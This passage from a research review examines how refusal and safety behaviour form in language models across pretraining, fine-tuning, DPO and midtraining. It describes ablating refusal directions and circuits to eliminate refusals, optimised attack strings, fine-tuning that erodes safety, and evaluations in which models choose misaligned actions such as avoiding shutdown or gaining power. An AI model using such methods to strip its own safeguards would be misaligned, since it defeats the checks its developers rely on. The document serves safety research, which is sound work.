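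There is also a mathematical reason to expect abilities to survive some kinds of post-training. DPO and many forms of reinforcement learning aim for a high reward but penalise movement away from the starting model. Bhalla and colleagues give the standard result for the ideal solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If two harmful answers receive the same reward, training leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. The model gives harmful answers less often, but the ones it gives are as good as before.

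For example, suppose a model refuses a request 20% of the time, and refusing earns 6β more reward than complying. The odds of refusal rise by a factor of e^6, or about 400, raising the refusal rate to 99%. If complying earns 3β more reward than refusing in a later stage, the rate drops to 83%. Real training only approximates this solution, and SFT normally has no such penalty, so the formula makes the second premise plausible but doesn't prove it.

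### A restraint on the first few tokens

Safety training may also leave most of a harmful answer untouched because it mainly changes how answers begin. Qi and colleagues found that the assistant version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful instructions. When they made the base model start its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had apparently learned in pretraining that, in ordinary text, someone who has just refused a request rarely goes on to fulfil it. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words.

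To check whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of base models and assistants on the same harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on, when the assistants predicted much as the base models did.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write examples for SFT don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, hardly any harmful continuations are left to penalise. This resembles the learning argument about copying, in which training strengthens a suppressor only where the unrestrained behaviour causes errors. Here, refusing at the start of an answer prevents the errors that would have trained the model to stop later in the answer.

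It also raises a doubt about whether refusal is the same kind of restraint as copy suppression. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of a token that other parts of the network are predicting. A refusal opening could be chosen because training raised its logit, without any part of the network suppressing the harmful answer. The model would still not give the answer, but the cause would be competition between two behaviours rather than one mechanism holding back another. The token-by-token comparison fits competition at least as well as suppression.

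More recent work shows that models carry information about harm well past the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by inserting, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, and reading the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to distinguish at the marker, and became easier as the answer went on. The states at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer while it has the information needed to stop, much as the early Pythia models could detect a repeated name without suppressing it.

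Changes in training can make the restraint extend further into an answer. Qi and colleagues did this by adding examples that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a form of DPO that teaches safety in stages. Across three models, it lowered the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO did. Between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. Both methods trained safety into models that already had their abilities, so a restraint added late can still affect more than the start of an answer.

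The variety of the refusals' openings also matters. Labunets fine-tuned copies of the OLMo-2 assistant to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different first words for the refusals. At similar refusal rates, the copies trained on more varied openings depended less on a single refusal direction. Refusal may therefore be easy to remove partly because the training examples are repetitive, which developers could change without moving safety training earlier.

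### Where the comparison with pretraining breaks down

Even if refusal and copy suppression both form after the behaviour they restrain, they are subject to different conditions afterwards. The suppressing head in Pythia 160M was active about 2% of the way through training. The rest of training used the same kind of text and the same loss that had produced the head. If the head had weakened, copying errors would have increased, and training would have strengthened it again.

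Refusal has no such guarantee. In the small model of copying given earlier, training strengthens the suppressor only while p, how often the model predicts the behaviour, is higher than q, how often the behaviour is right in the training data. q stays roughly constant during pretraining, but in post-training developers set it through their choice of examples, so it can change from one stage to the next. During safety training, q for harmful answers is close to zero, so training strengthens the restraint. If a later stage contains no harmful requests, training no longer strengthens the restraint, and nothing corrects it if other training happens to weaken it. If the later data favour compliance, q rises above p and training weakens the restraint, as seems to have happened with the preference data of Bhalla and colleagues.

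Safety examples also make up a small part of all training, which may limit how long their effect lasts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining were either web text or safety data. All the models then went through the same post-training, and those trained on the safety data lost less of their tendency to refuse during DPO. The size of the difference depended on how much pretraining the models had before those last tokens.

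| Tokens of pretraining | Safety data as a share of pretraining | Advantage after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | About 1% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | About 0.1% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | About 0.01% | 0.5 points |

The middle figure is uncertain, because results varied between random seeds by more than 3 points. Even so, the same safety data seem to have had less effect on a model with more pretraining. The protection was also a general tendency to refuse requests, including harmless ones.

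A restraint can outlast the conditions that produced it, as the suppressor in the list-sorting network did when it survived further training on ordinary lists. But the suppressor did no harm on those lists, so the training may have had little tendency to remove it. Refusal is a harder test because it conflicts with later training whenever the preferred answer is to comply. A fairer comparison would continue training Pythia on text in which copying a repeated name is always right, and measure how quickly the suppressing head weakens. If it weakened as quickly as refusal does on data that favour compliance, the change of objective would explain the loss of refusal better than anything peculiar to safety training.

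## The case that safety training strengthens what pretraining already built

Base models comply with most harmful requests but refuse some. On a rival view, these refusals come from the same parts of the network that a finished assistant uses to refuse, and safety training strengthens those parts and extends them to more requests. If so, "ability first, restraint second" describes the order in which developers train a model, but not what happens inside the network. For this view to be right, the assistant's refusals must depend on the mechanism that pretraining built. A base model's occasional refusals don't establish that, because safety training could have built a new mechanism that produces similar words.

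### Refusals before safety training

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and the chat models built on them. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average and the chat models 90%. Kissane and colleagues also report that both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

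To compare the mechanisms, they computed a refusal direction in each model from its average internal states on harmful and harmless instructions. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from an internal state c means subtracting the part of c that lies along r:

c without r = c − (c · r) r

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the refusal direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals. Adding it made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but also made them refuse harmless ones. The chat models' direction worked in the base models too. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had reinforced an existing mechanism in these two models.

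The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, did not fit this account. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing its refusal direction did not stop refusals in either the base model or the chat model. The chat model's refusals included long moral explanations, while the base model's were short and blunt, and sometimes stated that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. Kissane and colleagues think chat training may have changed the mechanism more in this model.

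### What pretraining text teaches about assistants

Pretraining can include safety data. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 appeared after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that the pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5 had similar data, its pretraining already included some of what other developers add in post-training.

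That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT. Pythia's do too, and one reply under the post reports that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were again claims that it was unable to comply.

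The jump from 13% to 100% suggests that these refusals depend on whose words the model is predicting. Polite assistants in stories and transcripts often refuse harmful requests, and a base model can predict those refusals like any other text. Safety training might then mostly make that character the default. This dependence on the speaker also makes refusal rates for base models hard to compare between papers that use different prompts. A model that predicts a refusal this way may not be holding back a harmful answer, and the same doubt applies to refusals in finished assistants.

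### A search for refusal circuits

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, went beyond directions and looked for the neurons responsible. They gave every neuron in a model's feed-forward blocks an on/off switch and left the model's weights unchanged. Then they trained the switches, using harmful requests that each came with a refusal and a harmful answer. The neurons left on form the circuit. The training minimised

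loss = error on refusals with only the circuit on + error on harmful answers with the circuit off + 0.05 × size of the circuit

The first term favours a circuit that can produce refusals without the other neurons. The second favours a circuit whose removal leaves a network that complies, and the third keeps the circuit small. Training works by small adjustments, but a switch is either on or off, so each switch has an underlying score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts this score, and the switch is on if the score is above 0.5.

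Yu and colleagues then tested the circuits on harmful requests from a different dataset.

| Model | Whole model refuses | Circuit alone refuses | Model without the circuit refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 0% |

Each circuit had less than 1% of the parameters, but it did not work entirely alone, because the search covered only feed-forward neurons and left every attention head in place.

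In a second test, Yu and colleagues gave the model 159 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests it complied with. As a control, they switched off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| | Attack success | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals | 61% | 1% | 23% |
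| | Attack success | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refusals | 36% | 1% | 42% |
| | Attack success | 42% | 88% | 35% |

The Llama result is the most convincing, since random removal left attack success almost unchanged. In Qwen, random removal eliminated most refusals and nearly doubled attack success, so part of the circuit's effect there may come from general damage to the model. The Mistral model in this test had already been instruction-tuned, so its result is weak evidence about what pretraining builds. The test also used only one random draw per model.

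### Found or assembled

The search could have assembled a refusing network that the base model never uses. Choosing about 10,000 neurons from more than a million is a kind of training, and the loss rewarded refusal directly. The isolated circuit refused every request, while the intact models refused fewer than half, so isolating it greatly changed the behaviour. The loss included no harmless requests, so a circuit that answered everything with "I cannot" would have scored as well as one that recognised harm.

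Switching the circuit off is not an independent test either, because the second term of the loss had trained the remaining neurons to comply. The results on new requests show that the chosen switch settings generalise, but not that the intact model produces its own refusals this way. However, the search used only 100 requests and 50 updates, which suggests that the neurons it selected were already well suited to producing refusals.

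Yu and colleagues repeated the search several times on the same checkpoint, and the resulting circuits overlapped by only 26% on average. This figure is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either, so two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons. Randomly chosen sets of neurons of this size would overlap by less than 1%, so the search repeatedly found some of the same neurons. Yu and colleagues take the low overlap to mean that the model can refuse in several redundant ways, and they suggest that the shared neurons may support basic language abilities.

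In the ablations, removing one refusal circuit stopped nearly all refusals, which is hard to reconcile with redundancy. If a model had several complete refusal circuits, the others should have kept working, much as backup heads took over the copying in GPT-2 Small. Every version of the circuit may need the neurons they share, or the second term of the loss may have selected neurons whose removal disrupts refusal, whatever their normal function.

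On the rival view, safety training should gradually modify an existing circuit. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained the base Llama-3-8B model on refusals and searched for the circuit again at each of the first 20 checkpoints, starting each search from the circuit they had just found. The overlap between successive circuits fell from 98% to 78%, and the base model's circuit overlapped with the later ones by about 60%. However, starting from the previous circuit makes the search more likely to find a similar one. Independent searches of an unchanged model find circuits that overlap by only 26%, so the continuity may come largely from the search procedure, and so may the drift. Repeating the chained search on an unchanged model would show how much drift the procedure produces by itself.

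Yu and colleagues found better evidence that these neurons matter when they restricted safety training to the circuit. Over four runs, Llama's attack success rate fell to 5% on average, compared with 20% when they trained an equal number of random neurons. The rates were 11% and 20% for Qwen, and 5% and 13% for the instruction-tuned Mistral. The circuit is evidently a better place to train refusal than random neurons. But training random neurons also lowered Llama's rate considerably, from 50% to 20%, so safety training can build refusal in neurons that weren't specially prepared for it.

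Strengthening the circuit did not always make refusal more general. On harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones, supervised fine-tuning of the circuit lowered Llama's attack success rate only from 64.5% to 62%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 50.5%. With direct preference optimisation, the rate was lower after training the circuit (48.5%) than after ordinary training (53%).

### Whether the assistant still uses the old mechanism

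Du and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of Llama and of the two models in which Kissane and colleagues had seen reinforcement. They removed a direction from each assistant, first one found in the assistant itself and then one found in its base model, and counted how many harmful requests the assistant still refused.

| Assistant | Nothing removed | Own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
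|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's direction transfers poorly in general, but their Qwen results support Kissane and colleagues. Removing the base direction disabled most of the Qwen assistant's refusals, though it did little in Gemma. Adding the base direction to make the assistants refuse harmless requests worked less well. It produced refusal rates of 27% in Qwen and 9% in Gemma, compared with 68% and 75% for the assistants' own directions.

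The two studies are compatible because they tested opposite transfers. Kissane and colleagues put the chat model's direction into the base model, where it worked. Du and colleagues also tried the reverse, putting the base model's direction into the chat model, and it mostly failed. So in Gemma, the base model can respond to the direction the chat model uses, but the chat model no longer depends much on the one found in the base model. This would happen if post-training had built a new way of triggering refusal on top of mechanisms that pretraining had already supplied.

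Experiments that move weights instead of directions are consistent with this view. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training, in two pairs of models. Refusal transferred mainly with the feed-forward weights and much less with the attention weights. The original attention heads therefore already supplied much of what the copied feed-forward blocks needed, as the early Pythia network did for the suppressing head from the finished model. Copying a selected subset of the feed-forward blocks balanced safety and usefulness better than copying them all, so the blocks do not contribute independently.

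### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The disagreement gets smaller if recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate steps. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and that refusal divides into recognition and execution. Pretraining could build the ability to recognise harmful requests, and post-training could add the decision to refuse them.

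*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced both through the training of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from before and after post-training. It measured the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The representation of moral content formed early in pretraining. At step 1,000, its cosine similarity to the final pretrained version was 0.869, and the similarity later rose to 0.999. A simple classifier could pick out moral content with 100% accuracy at every checkpoint tested. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the representation by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it there.

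Refusal developed differently. The direction that separates refused from accepted requests in the base model had a cosine of 0.155 with the refusal direction in the finished assistant. That is above the 0.070 that Reblitz-Richardson used as a threshold for chance, so the base model did have a weak precursor. Over 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, this precursor settled into its final form without becoming much more like the assistant's direction, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Splitting the prompts in half and recomputing both directions gave almost identical results, so noise does not explain the low cosine.

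This dates the assistant's refusal direction in OLMo-3 to post-training, and Labunets found one that influenced refusal in OLMo-2 by the end of supervised fine-tuning. A low cosine similarity does not rule out shared mechanisms, though. Some of the same earlier neurons can produce two different directions, and the Gemma results show that a base model may respond to a direction it does not normally use.

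Reblitz-Richardson also tested what the refusal decision depends on, using 42 pairs of matched requests. The experiment swapped part of the model's moral representation between the two requests in each pair, starting with a single direction for harm and then adding more moral content. Swapping more content changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what the harm direction alone had produced. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation.

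OLMo-3 gained a broad grasp of moral content in pretraining, and post-training connected refusal to a small part of it. Removing the refusal direction stopped the refusals but left the moral judgments nearly unchanged. Post-training therefore mostly added a new decision to refuse and barely changed the old representation, so "strengthening" describes it poorly. The restraint was not built from nothing, though, because the decision depended on the model already being able to recognise harm. The balance may differ between model families. Refusal seemed to draw on moral content more broadly in Llama-3.1-8B, and the sample was too small to tell for Qwen.

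Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar division of labour among its features, which are internal patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. Some features represent particular dangers and are active mostly on ordinary text. These feed into more general features for harmful requests, which are active mostly in conversations between a user and the assistant. Pretraining plausibly produced the specific features and fine-tuning connected them to the general ones, but this is an inference from the finished model.

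### When refusing is the default

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a kind of refusal that is on until something switches it off. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model says it can't find a record of such a person. "Can't answer" features produce this reply, and they appear to be active by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with the assistant. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent a known name suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". Artificially strengthening the known-name features on the Batkin question makes the model name a sport more or less at random.

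The same mechanism can cause errors. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognises his name and gives the title of a paper he did not write. Recognising the name apparently switches off the refusal, even though the model lacks the information needed to answer. This account is incomplete, because strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Some of the other interventions worked only at strengths well above normal.

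*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence on timing, because it used sparse autoencoders trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a model's internal states down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on names the model could give correct facts about, and others almost only on names it could not. The same features distinguished the two kinds of names for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

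Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the chat model. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B, it refused nearly every question, even one about LeBron James's birthplace. Removing that feature's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals about unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but could lead the model to invent a birth date for a made-up player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To produce these effects, the researchers added a vector about twice as large as the model's internal state, so the experiment is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally do.

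The unknown-name feature may also have acted as a restraint before the model learned to refuse. Strengthening it made later attention heads attend less to the name, including heads that normally retrieve facts about it. Even without refusals, this could help a model avoid recalling facts about the wrong person. That purpose is a guess, since the experiment shows the effect on attention but not why training produced it.

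Whether this carries over to harmful requests depends on how closely the two kinds of refusal are related. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared them using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had a question the model could not answer, a request it should not fulfil, and an acceptable version of each. In six chat models, the cosine similarity between the directions for the two refusals was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike.

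A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the models first commit to refusing and that later layers specify the reason. This overlap makes it reasonable to learn about one kind of refusal from the other. But all of these models had already been through post-training, so the overlap could have formed in pretraining or when post-training taught both kinds of refusal at once.

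The known-name features restrain the "can't answer" response, but if Claude resembles Gemma in this respect, they formed before that response did, which reverses the usual order. Without the conversation format, Claude 3.5 Haiku guesses that Michael Batkin plays pickleball, as a base model would, instead of declining the question. Fine-tuning presumably added the default refusal and connected it to features that already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A checkpoint study that dated only the features, and not this later connection, would put the restraint first. Ferrando and colleagues worked with finished base models, so it remains unknown when in pretraining the features appear.

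## Whether starting safety training earlier gives a firmer result

If refusal is easy to lose because developers add it late, adding it earlier should make it last longer. Researchers have tested this by putting safety data into pretraining at different points and comparing the finished models. The best starting point depends partly on whether "firmer" means that a model refuses more harmful requests when its training ends, keeps refusing after further training, or resists deliberate attacks.

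### Safety data at four points in pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced safety data at the start (0%), after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never (100%). Each model trained only on text rated safe until the safety data was introduced, so the 100% model trained entirely on such text.

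Sam and colleagues took the safety data from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Much of it was harmful web text that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had rewritten to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers. The most harmful pages became short conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, usually with a brief reason. In one set of runs, they also inserted a tag into harmful text, with a 5% chance at each token position. The model learns to predict this tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag is a running estimate of how harmful the text is.

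A method called SafeBeam uses that estimate while the model writes. It keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by a harm tag. Sam and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling, which picks each token from the ten most likely.

They tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after one further pass of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Every model's instruction tuning included refusal examples, so the experiment varied what came before the usual safety training without replacing it. In a separate test, they searched for a string of characters that would make each model start its answer to a harmful request with "Sure".

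| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, guided by harm tags |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Attack with an optimised string | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

*The best start is the one with the lowest attack success rate.*

Sam and colleagues are inconsistent about the results of ordinary sampling after the maths fine-tuning. They favour starting safety training at 0% or 20% in the caption of their graph, at about 20% in their description of the result, and at 20% or 60% in their summary of all the tests. Only the 20% start is favoured in all three places.

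With ordinary sampling, starting safety training at the very beginning did not give the safest base model or the safest instruction-tuned model, though the base model trained without safety data was the least safe. Sam and colleagues' conclusion that earlier is generally better is therefore too simple for this case. They suggest that a model may benefit from learning general text first. The differences may also be partly chance. The error ranges come from sampling answers repeatedly, so they don't show how much a second pretraining run would differ from the first.

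Starting safety training at 0% helps mainly when SafeBeam uses harm tags to guide the output. In that setup the model recognises harm, but an outside program does the restraining. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more easily in the internal states of models that had started earlier, especially with tags. An early start therefore seems to have improved recognition of harm more than refusal, which fits the finding in OLMo-3 that the two develop separately.

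Starting safety training earlier did little to reduce the models' helpfulness. Under ordinary sampling, models that started earlier complied with harmless requests slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more harmless requests, but the answers they did give were more helpful.

This experiment does not quite test whether a restraint is weaker when a model learns it after the behaviour. The late-start models spent the first 20% or 60% of pretraining on general language and knowledge rather than harmful text, because the harmful text was introduced together with the safety data. A closer test would include unaltered harmful text in every model's pretraining data from the start and vary only when the safety data begin.

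### Separating timing from amount

Another problem, which Sam and colleagues acknowledge, is that models with earlier starts also saw more safety data. If safety data made up a constant share of the text once introduced, the 0% model saw 2.5 times as much as the 60% model. The extra data could fully explain the results where the 0% start did best, but not those where the 20% or 60% start did best, because those models saw less safety data than the 0% model.

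A better design would give every model the same safety tokens and the same other text. One model could receive the safety tokens in the first fifth of pretraining and another in the last fifth, which keeps both the amount and the concentration equal. A third could receive half in each period, to show whether early exposure adds anything when the model has also seen safety data recently. All three would then go through the same post-training and harmless fine-tuning, with several random seeds. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the same text would still change the weights less near the end. Repeating the comparison at a constant learning rate would show how much that matters.

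Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, controlled the dose in this way for a harmless skill. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on web text, post-trained them on texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Each model saw the music texts once, but the share shown during pretraining instead of afterwards varied from none to all. Moving more of the texts into pretraining made the models worse at predicting music text right after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split is at neither extreme. They also say that retention improved consistently as the early share grew, so it is unclear how much of the music text should move into pretraining.

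In another experiment, post-training on music continued until it stopped helping. Models with and without early exposure then scored almost the same on music, but those with early exposure forgot less during the chemistry fine-tuning. The usual tests after safety training may therefore not show how well that training will last.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network in which each feature has a strength equal to the product of two weights, a and b. If β is the strength a task requires, training moves the weights in proportion to

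push on a = b(β − ab)

push on b = a(β − ab)

If both weights are zero, training can't change either one. A feature that only the music task uses therefore stays at zero when pretraining contains no music, and post-training can't create it. Post-training must alter features that other tasks share, and later fine-tuning overwrites them. If a fraction α of the pretraining data comes from the music task, the feature has an effective target of αβ, which can be enough for the network to learn it even when α is small. Fine-tuning on chemistry data doesn't change the feature, because those data don't use it.

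In a real network the weights would rarely be exactly zero, so post-training could probably still build the feature, but more slowly. The protection also depends on later training not using the feature. Training on maths problems may not use refusal, but training on borderline requests that the model should answer would use it directly.

### Early and late safety text in equal amounts

Two studies have compared putting safety text earlier or later in pretraining while keeping the amount of it the same. Neither found that earlier was better for refusal.

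*Similar Models Learn Differently* describes two copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model with one billion parameters. Both received 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. They then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Harmful requests from | Safety text first | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 | 2.6 |
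| BeaverTails | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest | 50.7 | 34.8 |

*Fall in the refusal rate during DPO, in percentage points.*

Refusal lasted better when the safety text came last. A related comparison suggests that this is not limited to DPO. During reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, refusal fell by 6 points in a model that had ended pretraining on safety text and by 17 points in one that had ended on web text. The content of the text also mattered, since text about how AI systems should behave did not consistently protect refusal, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

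The two orders differed by only 500 million tokens, about 50 billion tokens into pretraining. This is good evidence that later web text can undo the benefit of safety text, but it doesn't show what would happen if safety text were spread across pretraining from the first token.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested safety training from the first token in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and added short reflections to about a tenth of the documents. In each reflection, an assistant comments on the document in the first person, following a written set of principles (a "constitution"). One model saw the reflections throughout pretraining and another only near the end. Both learned from the same documents and reflections, but the late model saw the annotated documents a second time as context.

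The early model followed the constitution better and made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and hiding them to keep the drug available. The early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points.

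But the late model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) at least as well as the early one. Minder and colleagues then trained every model further on 60,000 chemistry examples. The share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting safety training early gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought that share back to about 2%. Without those examples, the models' choices in the dilemmas also got worse, but the early models kept their lead.

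The same contrast appeared when Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction. Every model lost its resistance to harmful requests, but the early models still scored higher on the constitution and the dilemmas. The researchers conclude that values lie deeper than refusals. But the tests also differ in form. For the constitution and the dilemmas, the researchers compared the probabilities of given options, so the models never had to act on a choice or withhold an answer they could have written. The early models' gain on the dilemmas also appeared only when post-training used the same style of reflection as pretraining.

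These results are compatible with those of Feng and colleagues, who compared pretraining with post-training. Some exposure to a skill before post-training can make the skill last longer, even if the exposure doesn't come early in pretraining. The evidence so far shows no disadvantage to teaching refusal late in pretraining, but general preferences may benefit from an earlier start.

### Text about how AI systems behave

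Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to influence models by changing how their pretraining text describes AI systems. They generated articles, stories and other documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and added these documents at different points, including midtraining, a stage at the end of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data.

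The researchers tested the models on thousands of questions, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. Every model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| When the documents were added | Amount (tokens) | Base model | After post-training | With a prompt to be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
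| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Just after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

*Share of questions on which the model chose the misaligned action. The prompt in the last column also asked the model to be helpful and honest.*

In the base models, adding the documents later worked best. After post-training, models given the documents throughout did slightly better than models given them only at the very end, but this took eleven times as much text. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can get most of the benefit by adding the documents late, which would let them improve an existing base model without starting again.

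The table also gives some evidence for starting early. Post-training raised the misalignment rate by 4 points in the model that had seen the documents throughout, by 18 in the midtraining model and by 14 in the last one. The effects of starting late were larger at first but wore off more. The model that saw the documents throughout also saw more of them, which could explain this as easily as the earlier start. Timing alone also can't explain why midtraining did worse than both starting earlier and starting later. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so some of the pattern may be chance.

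They also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment stayed near its level at the end of post-training, regardless of the pretraining data. They saw no sign of elasticity, a tendency for models to return to what they learned in pretraining. Since none of the models changed much, this test could not show whether an earlier start made good behaviour last longer.

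### How much later training midtraining survives

Midtraining can make a model much safer without any early safety data. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 base models write notes and reasoned answers to harmful and ordinary prompts. They trained each model on about 200 million tokens of its own filtered output. Average attack success fell from 30.4% to 8.4% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 34.1% to 6.6% in the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 25.4% to 4.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues report that the models largely kept this safety through later fine-tuning on general data alone, and much of it through reinforcement learning with no reward for safety.

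The researchers did not try the same data at an earlier point, so the study gives no direct evidence about timing. It also shows that the names of the stages are loose, because part of the data used the chat format of an assistant, as supervised fine-tuning does. The smallest model's average score on general tasks rose from 29.8 to 58.6, so the training probably also taught it how to answer questions.

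Later training data that oppose the midtraining are a harder test. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

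Changing just 164 of those examples to favour profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. The model still knew the charter from midtraining and, when asked in conversation, claimed to prefer following rules, but the small amount of later data determined its behaviour. The earlier arithmetic predicts this when later training rewards the restrained behaviour, though the change was strikingly fast.

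Midtraining helped more with rules that later training did not cover. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The gains shrank when the midtraining text described the two rules without showing any dispatcher applying them.

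*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a better result against harmful fine-tuning, using midtraining meant to limit what a model later picks up from unsafe examples. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the rate of misaligned answers with this midtraining was 21% instead of 49% on similar questions, and 17% instead of 41% on other kinds. But acting earlier had no advantage over inoculation prompting, which gives the model explicit context for the unsafe examples during the fine-tuning itself. Inoculation prompting did better on similar questions and about as well on the others.

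### Restraining harmful text, removing it or keeping it

Developers can change the order in which a model learns a behaviour and learns to restrain it by moving safety data within training. They can also remove the material that teaches the behaviour, or deliberately let the model learn the behaviour first.

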